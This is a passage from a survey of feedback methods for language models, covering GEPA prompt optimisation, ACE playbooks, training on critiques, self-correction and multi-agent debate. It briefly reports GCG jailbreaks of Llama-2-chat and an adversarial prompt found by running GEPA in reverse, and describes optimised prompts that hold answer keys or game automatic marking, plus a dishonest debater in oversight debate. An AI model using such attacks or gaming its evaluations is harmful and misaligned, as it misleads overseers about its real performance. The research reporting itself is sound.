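The critic also shares the model's defects. If the model cannot detect some kind of harm, it will tend to write the harmful answer and then approve it. A separate reward model or a different critic can help if its training covered that kind of harm.

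Preference training also has gaps. Llama-2-7B-chat was trained with RLHF, yet GCG attacks succeeded against it about 40% of the time until Wang and colleagues added a check. For safety, a feedback loop may be most useful as a second barrier that catches some of the harmful responses preference training fails to prevent.

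## Can lessons in words be reused across tasks, or should they be trained into the weights?

A feedback loop inside a single query saves nothing for later queries. The advice in the robotics example was discarded with the prompt, so the next user who asks about chemistry departments gets a first draft with the same gaps. Reflexion keeps its notes longer, but only across repeated attempts at one task.

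Developers can keep what a loop has learned in two ways. They can save the lessons as text and put them in every later prompt, or they can train the model on the feedback so that its weights change. Saving text means looking for one context $\phi$ that works for many queries, instead of a new one each time:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\phi)}\big[\mu(y,m)\big]$$

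Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the range of queries the developer cares about, $m$ is what is needed to mark an answer (such as a correct solution or a set of tests), and $\mu$ is the mark, from 0 to 1.

### GEPA: improving a prompt by reflection

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, search for such a context automatically. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. The developer supplies a system with simple starting prompts, some training examples, and a scoring function that returns comments as well as a number. The developer also sets a budget of rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system on one example, including its score. The search then goes as follows:

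1. Split the examples into a feedback set and a validation set. Score the starting prompts on every validation example and put them in a pool as the first candidate.
2. Pick a candidate from the pool.
3. Run it on three examples from the feedback set and record its reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The scoring function adds comments, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that a search missed.
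4. Show a language model the current prompt, these records and the comments, and have it write a new prompt. Its instructions ask for niche facts about the task and for any strategy that generalises.
5. Run the new prompt on the same three examples. If the score doesn't improve, discard the prompt. If it does, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average validation score.

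A system may have several prompts, say one for searching and one for answering. Each round rewrites only one of them.

The "Pareto" part of GEPA is how it chooses a prompt in step 2. Suppose there are three validation examples. Prompt A solves the first two, B solves only the third, and C solves only the second. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every example and better on the first. It then picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best. B has the lower average, but it may contain a lesson that A lacks. On four tasks, always improving the top candidate raised the mean score by 6.0 points, while GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4.

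One of the evolved prompts instructs a model to write the second search query for a question that needs several Wikipedia articles. The prompt began as a single sentence naming the inputs and the output, and grew to a page. It now tells the model to look for what the first search did not find and to avoid paraphrasing the question. For example, if the first document describes a small parish and the question concerns the whole region, the model should search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The rule is general, but the example seems to come from a training question.

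### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The scores came from the tasks' own metrics, not from people's preferences, so the experiment compares lessons kept as text with lessons trained into the weights but provides little evidence about RLHF or DPO.

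The experiments used Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, in groups of 12. It trained through LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. HoVer, like HotpotQA, requires a system to find several Wikipedia articles. IFBench tests unusual formatting instructions. In PUPA, a trusted model must get help from an outside model without revealing private details.

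| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mean | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average, but nearly all of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, the lead averages 0.7 points. HotpotQA and HoVer are also the tasks where GEPA received comments naming the documents that the search still had to find, while GRPO received only a score. Agrawal and colleagues would say that their method is meant to use such information, since a single score leaves it out. Still, the comparison tests the effect of richer feedback together with the effect of storing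 the result as text.

The paper's other headline figure is "up to 35x fewer rollouts". That ratio comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO's final score was slightly below the starting prompt's. GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO when its full budgets are counted.

GRPO may also have had too little training to reach its full performance. It gained less than 4 points on average, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. But they tried several settings by hand, and training all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap. The safest conclusion is that written lessons improve performance faster than weight training when rollouts are scarce. On AIME, where there is little task-specific information to write down, GRPO was already 6 points ahead.

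GEPA also works on models with closed weights. On GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the mean score over the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts it had evolved for Qwen3 8B scored 62.0 on GPT-4.1 mini without any changes.

In another experiment, reusing lessons worked better than a loop that starts afresh for each task. GPT-4o wrote low-level programs for an AMD chip, revising each up to ten times in response to compiler errors and speed measurements. The resulting programs used 4.3% of the chip's vector capacity on average. Adding one prompt from GEPA to every query raised the average to 26.9%. GEPA had evolved the prompt on these same programs, so the result shows that lessons can carry over within a set of tasks but does not show whether they help with new ones.

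### Later tests of GEPA

Two tests from October 2026 used newer models. In the first, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, started from one-line prompts and had Claude Opus 4.8 write the revisions. They also tested SkillOpt, which makes small edits to a document of advice and keeps an edit only if it raises a validation score. The figures are percentages on questions that neither method had seen:

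| Model and task | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MATH-500 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

The 20-point gain on HotpotQA did not reappear, but the task had changed. The model now received ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, so GEPA had no search step to improve, and the one-line prompt already did well. With Qwen, GEPA found no better prompt than the one it started with, so it returned that one.

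The gains in mathematics are solid, though part of them doesn't reflect better mathematics. DeepSeek's new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular form, both of which make answers easier to mark automatically. Giummarra and colleagues attribute that model's improvement mainly to how it presented its answers.

SkillOpt did real damage on HotpotQA. With DeepSeek it accepted one edit out of 20, which told the model to include qualifying phrases. The validation score rose by 0.8 points, and the score on new questions fell by 6.2. Trying many prompts on a small validation set makes this kind of error likely, because the winner is partly the luckiest. If $k$ candidates are no better than the starting prompt, the best of them will still appear to be better by roughly

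$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the spread of the score differences between two prompts from one example to the next. For GEPA on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, $n = 100$, $k = 9$ and $\sigma_\Delta = 0.181$, which gives 3.8 points. The gain on the validation set was 1.3, well within what luck would produce. On MATH-500 the formula gives 3.4 points and the gain was 6.0, and that one held up. Giummarra and colleagues present the formula as a rough guide, since successive prompts resemble one another and are not independent tries.

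The other October test examined whether an optimised prompt contained a reusable method or just answers to the examples it was optimised on. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, applied GEPA to a GPT-5.4 agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. They used 24 examples for feedback and 24 for validation, then tested the agent on 500 questions about entirely different topics. The score, which mostly reflects whether the citations support the claims, rose by 0.202 on the validation set and by 0.079 on the new topics (from 0.702 to 0.781). The lessons transferred, but the validation score overstated their benefit on new topics by a factor of about two and a half.

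Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap came from choosing a prompt that happened to score well on 24 examples with a noisy judge, rather than from memorisation. Nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key to training questions, but the key did not improve scores even on those questions. The other half gave simple advice, and a hand-written version of it reproduced most of the gain.

They also tested GEPA with one overall number as feedback instead of comments on each aspect of the citations, and the resulting prompts did worse than the starting prompt on new topics. Each version had only two runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but this is the most direct evidence so far that the improvement comes from the words in the feedback.

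The answer key is also relevant to *P^2O* (2026), which combines GEPA's prompts with weight training. *P^2O* argues that a prompt cannot retain memorised answers, because each new prompt must also do better on held-out problems. This test rules out prompts that contain only answers, but a prompt that mixes answers with useful rules could still pass, since GEPA accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole.

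Transferring lessons to different tasks is harder. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, optimised a GPT-5.5 agent on a set of hard command-line tasks and then added new ones. With GEPA, the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about particular tasks. The agent's pass rate on the original set rose from 62.5% to 70.8%, but on the enlarged set it was 54.5%, against 56.8% for the unoptimised agent. These percentages imply 24 and 25 passes out of 44. If the results on the original tasks carried over, the optimised agent passed 7 of the 20 new tasks and the unoptimised agent passed 10. This is weak evidence of harm, and the method that won the comparison belongs to the researchers' own company, but the result suggests that a long list of specific lessons is of little help with unfamiliar work.

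One cause may be that each rewrite responds to only three examples. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA* that fixing those three can leave other errors uncorrected or break something that worked. Their version of GEPA swaps at most one of the three for an example that targets a known weakness of the current prompt. It reached higher average validation scores than ordinary GEPA on six benchmarks with the same number of rollouts.

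### A playbook that grows

GEPA rewrites a whole prompt at a time. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loses detail. Its example comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model keeps rewriting its own notes. After 60 steps, the notes held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

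The ACE method keeps a list of short entries, each with one strategy, fact or common mistake. Every entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped and how often it misled the model. Under three separate prompts, the model attempts a task and marks which entries were useful, then draws lessons from the result, then turns those lessons into new entries or corrections. Ordinary code merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. Because no step rewrites the whole list, it can't be wiped out all at once.

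AppWorld tests agents on everyday jobs in simulated apps such as email. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the basic agent averaged 42.4%. GEPA raised this to 46.4% and ACE raised it to 59.4%. ACE still reached 57.2% without correct answers to learn from, because the agent could see whether its code ran.

Without such a signal, the method becomes unreliable. FiNER asks a model to label terms in financial reports, where nothing crashes if a label is wrong. ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when it could see the correct labels of the training examples. Without labels, it reached 71.1%, and a version that learned as it went fell to 67.3%, below the original 70.7%. A stored mistake does more harm than a bad critique of a single query because it goes into every later prompt.

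### Training on revised answers

The other way to keep a lesson is to train on the answer that the feedback produced, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI, described earlier. The training target excluded the critiques and the harmful first drafts, so training made the model tend to answer in the revised way from the start. In human comparisons, the trained model was less harmful but also less helpful than the model that had written the drafts.

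In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had human annotators read a model's summary of a Reddit post and describe its most important shortcoming. A version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions based on the comment and picked the one that followed it best. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone. They call this method imitation learning from language feedback.

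After training on 5,000 examples, they asked people to compare the model's summaries with ones that annotators had written:

| Method | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on the revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, plus best-of-64 with a reward model | 50.8% |

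Training on revisions slightly outperformed the other kinds of training. Each of those figures has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lead over training on human-written summaries could be chance, though it also appeared with smaller training sets. Selection helped more, since the untrained model with best-of-64 beat every trained model that answered only once. Using selection and training together brought the summaries level with human ones, which is a good argument for combining training with work at inference time.

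The comments explain only part of the benefit. People preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a comment, 63.9% when it had the human comment, and 69.1% when it also chose the best of five revisions. The set of summaries and the human evaluations together cost about $40,000.

### Training on the comments themselves

A revision carries over only what the reviser took from the comment. Luo, Liu and colleagues wanted to keep the comment too. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model on pairs of answers and comments, good and bad alike, with the comment $c$ placed before the question:

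$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

The model learns what sort of answer draws what sort of comment. At test time the user puts a favourable comment in front of the question, such as "Accurate and clear", and the model writes an answer to match. The ideal result has a familiar form:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

This is the RLHF solution given earlier, with the probability of receiving comment $c$ replacing the exponential of the reward. In a second phase, the model generates answers conditioned on favourable comments, receives new comments on those answers, and trains on them.

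The comments clearly entered the weights. After the first phase, the model got 68.5% of MATH-500 right when the prompt began with praise and 17.1% when it began with a comment calling the answer incoherent. Over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B went from 27.0% to 38.7% after both phases, about the same as the 38.4% that GRPO reached using numerical scores from the same judge.

Luo and colleagues say that their method needs no verifier and no data filtering, but their first phase filtered the questions and required knowing the correct answers. They dropped questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, then took one right and one wrong answer for each remaining question. GPT-5-nano, not people, wrote the comments. When they used comments in the style of an ordinary user instead of an expert reviewer, accuracy fell by 2.5 points, which is encouraging for anyone with a lot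 of casual feedback.

When the favourable comments included praise for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, received more of that praise, trained on it and wrote even shorter answers. The researchers had to remove comments about length to keep training stable. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, raises a different worry, that a model trained to act on whatever critique it receives may learn to follow wrong critiques.

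### Training models to correct themselves, and training on debates

Instead of training on the results of feedback, developers can train the skill of revising. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their model answers a problem twice, with a fixed instruction between the attempts to fix any error. During training, a program checks both answers, and the second earns a bonus in proportion to how much it improves on the first:

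$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big)$$

Without the bonus, a model can do well by giving its best answer first and repeating it. The bonus also heavily penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one.

Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on competition mathematics on its first attempt and 41.4% after trying to correct itself, a decline like the one Huang and colleagues had found. After training, it scored 60.0% and then 64.4%. It needed correct answers only during training. Intrinsic self-correction therefore fails partly because models haven't practised it, although better first answers contributed more to the overall gain than revision did.

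A group of models can also supply the training signal. In *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025), Srivastava, Bi and colleagues had copies of a model debate problems, then used reinforcement learning on the debates to train a single model without being given the correct answers. They report an average gain of 8.9 points across six open models on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K. The trained model answers alone, so it doesn't need a debate for every query. But when the group agrees on a wrong answer, training makes that mistake more likely. A majority vote among independent answers can provide a similar signal more simply, so the case for training on debates depends on whether debate produces better answers than a vote.

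### Choosing between text and weights

The two approaches differ most in how much data they need:

| Experiment | Examples | Source of feedback | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA on the research agent | 24, plus 24 for validation | Language model judges | Two prompts |
| GEPA on HotpotQA | 150, plus 300 for validation | A scoring program | The system's prompts |
| Training on revised summaries | 5,000 | Paid annotators | Weights |
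| Training on comments | Drawn from 251,000 problems | GPT-5-nano | Weights |

A developer with a few dozen examples can reasonably try a prompt, but would struggle to train a model on them without overfitting. However, small example sets also made the validation scores in the GEPA experiments very unreliable.

Text is also the only choice when users cannot train the weights. Scheurer and colleagues trained the plain version of GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface did not support training the instruction-following version that wrote the revisions.

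Anyone can inspect a stored lesson by reading it. Lumer and colleagues found the answer key by looking at the prompt. If the same answers had been trained into a model's weights, finding them would have taken specially designed tests. But reading won't catch every problem, because a prompt that looks harmless can do a lot of damage. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for instructions that lower a model's score, and it produced a few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins. Adding these cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began writing out the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

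A lesson stored as one entry in a list is easy to remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest deleting entries when information turns out to be wrong or the law requires a company to delete it. If the lesson was trained into the weights, a developer can return to an earlier copy or remove a LoRA add-on, but that undoes everything learned since, along with the mistake.

Trained weights persist better than stored text, just as they persist better than a feedback loop, and they don't take up space in every prompt as stored text does. In Giummarra and colleagues' test with Qwen, GEPA's prompt for mathematics raised the average input from 163 tokens to 1,414. However, a company that replaces its model can move the text to the new one, which it can't do with trained weights, though the text doesn't always help the new model. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*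 (2026) found that written advice taken from one model helped others predict exceptions and solve programming problems, but gave no consistent benefit for predicting a program's inputs or outputs.

For most developers, keeping lessons as text is the better place to start because it needs less data and makes mistakes easier to find and undo. Training makes more sense for skills that are hard to put into words, such as knowing when to leave a correct answer alone, and for behaviour that has to hold even without the right prompt.

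## How do several models critique, debate and combine answers?

Several models can share the work of answering a question. They may answer separately and compare results, argue with one another, or comment on one another's drafts. The many published methods differ mainly in what each model reads and in who picks the final answer:

| Method | What the models read | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | The question only | A count of the answers |
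| Multi-agent debate | The question and every agent's last answer | A count of the final answers |
| Sparse debate | The question and a few agents' last answers | A count of the final answers |
| Centralised debate | One central model reads all the answers | Mostly the central model |
| Opposing debaters | The debate so far | A judge model |
| Writer and critic | The critic reads the draft | Whichever model writes the last version |
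| Mixture-of-Agents | All the answers from the previous layer | The model in the last layer |
| Debate for oversight | The debaters may read material that the judge can't | A judge who may know less than the debaters |

In this literature, an "agent" is often just one copy of a model with its own conversation. It doesn't have to search, run code or take any other action.

### Debate step by step

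Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the basic procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. A program copies the other agents' answers, including their reasoning, into each agent's conversation and asks for an updated answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

Du and colleagues mostly relied on the agents ending up with the same answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the usual last step in later work, a majority vote over the final answers. In symbols, with $N$ agents and $T$ exchanges,

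$$y_{i,0} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y_{i,t} \sim \pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid x, \{y_{j,t-1} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\big), \qquad \hat{y} = \operatorname{majority}(y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T})$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s answer after $t$ exchanges, and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents whose last answers agent $i$ can read, including itself. The procedure generates $N(T+1)$ answers in total. It has no separate critique step, so any comments on the other agents' work are part of the new answer.

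Here is a made-up debate on a question from Du and colleagues' experiments. Courtney reports that 48 people attended a concert, and Kelly correctly points out that this overstates the number by 20%. Since 48 is 120% of the true number, 40 people attended.

| Agent | Round 1: alone | Round 2: after reading the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | Solves $1.2x = 48$ and answers 40 | Adopts B's method and answers 38 |
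| B | Takes 20% off 48, gets 38.4 and answers 38 | Sees that 38.4 plus 20% is only about 46, and answers 40 |
| C | Solves $1.2x = 48$ and answers 40 | Keeps 40 |

In the second round, the other agents' responses lead B to switch to the correct answer, 40, and A to switch to the wrong answer, 38. The vote returns 40, as it would have before the debate. If C had also switched to 38, the debate would have changed the result from correct to wrong.

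A's mistake comes from a published debate between two agents. The first agent wrote that the other's solution was incorrect, but then repeated the same calculation and abandoned its own right answer. Both ended with the wrong answer, 38. In another published debate, the agents had to work out how many people John loses to if he arm-wrestles 20 and beats 80% of them. One agent set up a faulty equation and concluded that he lost to 25 people. After reading the other agent's calculation that 20% of 20 is 4, it changed its answer to 4.

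Debate can also produce an answer that no agent gave at first, which a vote cannot do. In one example, the models had to work out how long Carla takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. A restart 40% of the way through takes 20 minutes, and she then has to begin the download again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT worked out the correct total of 160 minutes, with 40 before the restart, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download.

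### The original results

Du and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-3.5, usually with three agents and two rounds. The number of answers in the table counts the independent answers as the first round, as their transcripts do. The chess score is the advantage that the chess program Stockfish sees after the suggested move, and the other figures are percentages:

| Method | Answers per question | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Chess moves | Biographies | MMLU | Legal chess moves |
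|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 91.4 | 66.0 | 63.9 | 29.3 |
| One agent, reflecting | 2 or more | 72.1 | 75.0 | 102.1 | 68.3 | 57.7 | 38.8 |
| Majority vote | 3 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 102.2 | – | – | – |
| Debate | 6 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 122.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest on every task, but every baseline used less computation. The majority vote counted three answers while debate generated six, and the debate prompts were longer because they contained other agents' solutions. On GSM8K, the four-point lead over the vote is well within the margin of error, since each figure has a standard error of nearly four points. The lead in arithmetic is much larger, but some of it may come from a second, more careful attempt. In one published debate, an agent first gave a wrong number with no working and wrote out its working only in round 2.

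Du and colleagues left out the vote on the last three tasks because, they write, individual answers are hard to compare. That is true of biographies but not of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, where a program could easily have counted the answers. Choi and colleagues later separated the effects of voting and debate, and found that voting alone accounted for most of the gain usually credited to debate.

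The biographies were meant to show that debate removes false facts. The agents wrote about computer scientists, and when they disagreed about a date or an employer, they often dropped or corrected it. But the scoring checked only whether a biography agreed with facts taken from Wikipedia, so it could miss an invented award. Debate can also spread an error. One published pair of biographies covers Stephen Bourne, who wrote the Bourne shell, a Unix program. In round 1, only one agent credited him with its successor, bash, which Brian Fox wrote. In round 2, both credited him with work on it.

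How readily the agents agree depends on the prompt. They agreed more slowly and reached better final answers when the prompt presented the other answers as "additional advice" than when it asked for an update based on the others' opinions. Du and colleagues found the models generally fairly agreeable and suggest that preference training may be a cause. They also found that an agent was hard to persuade when many copies of the model gave the same first answer. When the copies disagreed, they usually quickly agreed on an answer and then affirmed it confidently, whether or not it was right.

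### Limiting what each agent reads

In full debate, every agent reads every answer, so the prompts grow with the number of agents. Sparse debate makes $\mathcal{N}(i)$ smaller. For example, five agents might be arranged in a ring, with each reading only its two neighbours' answers. Du and colleagues instead had a model summarise the other answers before passing them on, which shortened the prompts and improved performance.

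In centralised debate, one model reads all the answers and writes the updated one. *ChatLLM Network* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version, in which three copies of ChatGPT passed their answers to a fourth, the "leader". During training, the copies were also told whether their answers were right, so the network learned from labelled examples as well as from discussion. The main task was working out a hidden rule for sorting triples of numbers into three categories. The leader reached 52.8% accuracy at its best but only 38.3% at the end of training, when a single ChatGPT without feedback scored 40.0%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so this is weak support for the design.

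Choi and colleagues compared the three layouts using five copies of a small model. With Qwen2.5 7B and two exchanges, full debate averaged 73.8% over seven benchmarks, sparse debate 73.3% and centralised debate 65.5%. The pattern was similar for Llama 3.1 8B, at 69.3%, 69.9% and 60.9%. Reading fewer answers therefore made little difference to accuracy, while relying on one central model lowered it by about eight points. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 43% with centralised debate, against 81% for a single agent. This is probably because the central model's mistakes affect every agent, whereas in the other layouts the other agents can outvote one agent's mistake.

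### Opposing debaters and a judge

Debating models may agree too soon if none is instructed to disagree. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having one model answer first and instructing a second to disagree. A judge model evaluates the exchange after each round and ends the debate if it classifies a solution as correct. Otherwise the debate continues for up to three rounds, and the judge then extracts an answer from the whole transcript.

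One test question asks how many turns a circle makes when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The answer is four. The small circle makes three turns because the large circumference is three times its own, and one more by travelling around the large circle. GPT-3.5 gave the tempting answer of three and confirmed it on reflection. In the debate, the second debater objected that this left out the extra turn, and the judge accepted the objection.

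On 200 such trick questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with majority voting and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% alone. However, the choice of questions favours debate. GPT-3.5's first answer was wrong about three times in four, so a model told to disagree with it was usually right to do so. On questions that a model mostly gets right, the same instruction could do harm, as telling models to find problems in correct answers did in the self-correction experiments described earlier.

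They also tested Chinese-to-English translation on sentences that make little sense when translated word for word. For example, one that literally reads "eat up an enemy division" means to destroy it. Professional translators rated the results from 1 to 5. On sentences with ambiguous words, debate raised GPT-3.5's score from 3.14 to 3.78, above GPT-4's 3.41. On sentences with two kinds of ambiguous grammar, GPT-3.5 with debate led GPT-4 by only 0.04 and 0.02. Each debate took at least three model calls, whereas GPT-4 answered in one.

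Most debates stopped after one round, and forcing them to continue lowered translation quality. Moving from two debaters to four also lowered the human rating, from 3.69 to 3.49, because the models tracked one another's views less reliably as the transcript grew. Du and colleagues, however, had found that more agents helped in arithmetic. Both experiments used models from 2023, which handled long prompts poorly, so neither result is strong evidence of the best debate size today.

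The judge can be biased too. With GPT-4 as judge, the GPT-4 debater beat the GPT-3.5 debater 136 to 52 when it spoke second and 120 to 77 when it spoke first. Liang and colleagues conclude that a judge favours its own model, but GPT-4 was also the better translator and may have deserved to win. Having GPT-3.5 judge the same pairings would have helped separate the two explanations.

Telling models to argue does not necessarily make them reconsider. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on 50 questions about political and social issues, using GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. When told to be friendly, the models reported strong agreement with the previous argument in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the combination of models, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. But their final choice matched their initial one in 92% to 97% of cases,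 so a heated transcript is poor evidence that any model changed its position. Because these questions have no correct answer, the experiment does not show whether the models should have changed their answers.

### A writer and a critic from different families

In a simpler arrangement, one model writes a draft and another reviews it. Models from different developers should share fewer blind spots than two copies of one model, but there is little research evidence for pairing them.

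In the Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT improved Vicuna's answers, but ChatGPT did even better working alone. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT and Bard debate 20 GSM8K problems. Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and together they solved 17. There was no debate between two copies of ChatGPT for comparison, so the result doesn't show that mixing model families caused the three-problem gain over ChatGPT alone.

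### Mixture-of-Agents

For open-ended requests, where a program can't count votes, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, have later models combine earlier answers into a new one:

1. In the first layer, several models called proposers answer the request independently.
2. Each model in the next layer receives the request and all those answers. The prompt tells it to evaluate them critically, since some may be biased or wrong, and to write a single refined response.
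3. Further layers do the same with the answers from the layer before.
4. In the last layer, one model, the aggregator, writes the final answer.

In one example, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth". One proposer mentions that Rob Thomas and Carlos Santana collaborated on it, another mentions that it topped the American charts for 12 weeks, and a third describes the guitar work. The aggregator includes all three points in its reply. Picking the best answer would have lost two of them. Wang and colleagues found that combining answers worked better than having the aggregator pick one.

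Their main system used six open models in three layers, with Qwen1.5 110B writing the final answer. It scored 65.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, then the best single model on that benchmark. The system made 13 model calls per answer (six, six and one), while each single model made one. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, it scored 9.25, slightly behind GPT-4 Turbo's 9.31.

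A smaller experiment allows a fairer comparison. It used two layers, with Qwen1.5 110B as the aggregator throughout, and changed only where the proposals came from:

| Proposals | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| One answer | 47.8 |
| Six answers from Qwen1.5 110B | 56.7 |
| One answer from each of six models | 61.3 |

Using six answers from the same model instead of one added 8.9 points, and using answers from six different models added another 4.6. So about two-thirds of the total gain came from having more answers to combine.

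Another of their results weakens the case for mixing models. The score was 63.8 when WizardLM 8x22B, the strongest of the six models on this benchmark, supplied all the proposals, compared with 61.3 for the mixture. That run also seems to have used six samples, because Qwen's score in the same experiment matches the one in the table. Self-MoA, a 2025 method, builds on this idea by combining repeated answers from one strong model. *VeriMoA* (2025) cites an analysis which found that results depend more on the quality of the proposals than on their diversity. Adding a weaker model for variety can therefore lower the score.

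The choice of aggregator matters even more. With the same six proposers, the score ranged from 41.5 with DBRX as the aggregator to 61.3 with Qwen1.5 110B. WizardLM was the best proposer but scored 52.9 as an aggregator, barely above the 51.3 it scored alone. A good answer from an early layer is lost if a later model leaves it out or replaces it with a mistake. Users also see no output until the last layer starts writing.

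Mixture-of-Agents prompts each model to judge the answers it receives but doesn't require a written critique. *ReM-MoA* (2026) adds a reviewer that scores earlier solutions from 1 to 10 and explains each score. Later models receive a selection of solutions with these comments and are prompted to learn from what the high-scoring ones did well and what the low-scoring ones got wrong. This resembles TPO's contrast between a good answer and a bad one, but with a written review instead of a reward model's score.

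### Debate that helps a weaker judge

The methods above use debate to produce a better answer. An older proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), uses it for oversight, to help someone judge answers that they could not produce or check alone. As Du and colleagues describe it, AI agents take turns presenting evidence, and people assess the debate and decide what is safe. Khan and colleagues (2024) also work on debate for oversight, which Qian distinguishes from debate meant to improve the models' joint answer.

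The prompts in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) give two debaters a background text and a question, and assign each an answer to defend. Over several rounds, each debater tries to persuade a judge that its own answer is right and the other is wrong. The judge sees the question and the debate transcript but not the background text, then chooses between the two answers.

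Suppose two debaters argue about why a character in a long story left home, and one has to defend a false reason. That debater can quote a misleading line, but its opponent can quote the next paragraph, which gives the real reason. The hope is that honest arguments are harder to rebut in this way than dishonest ones, so a judge who hasn't read the story will usually choose correctly.

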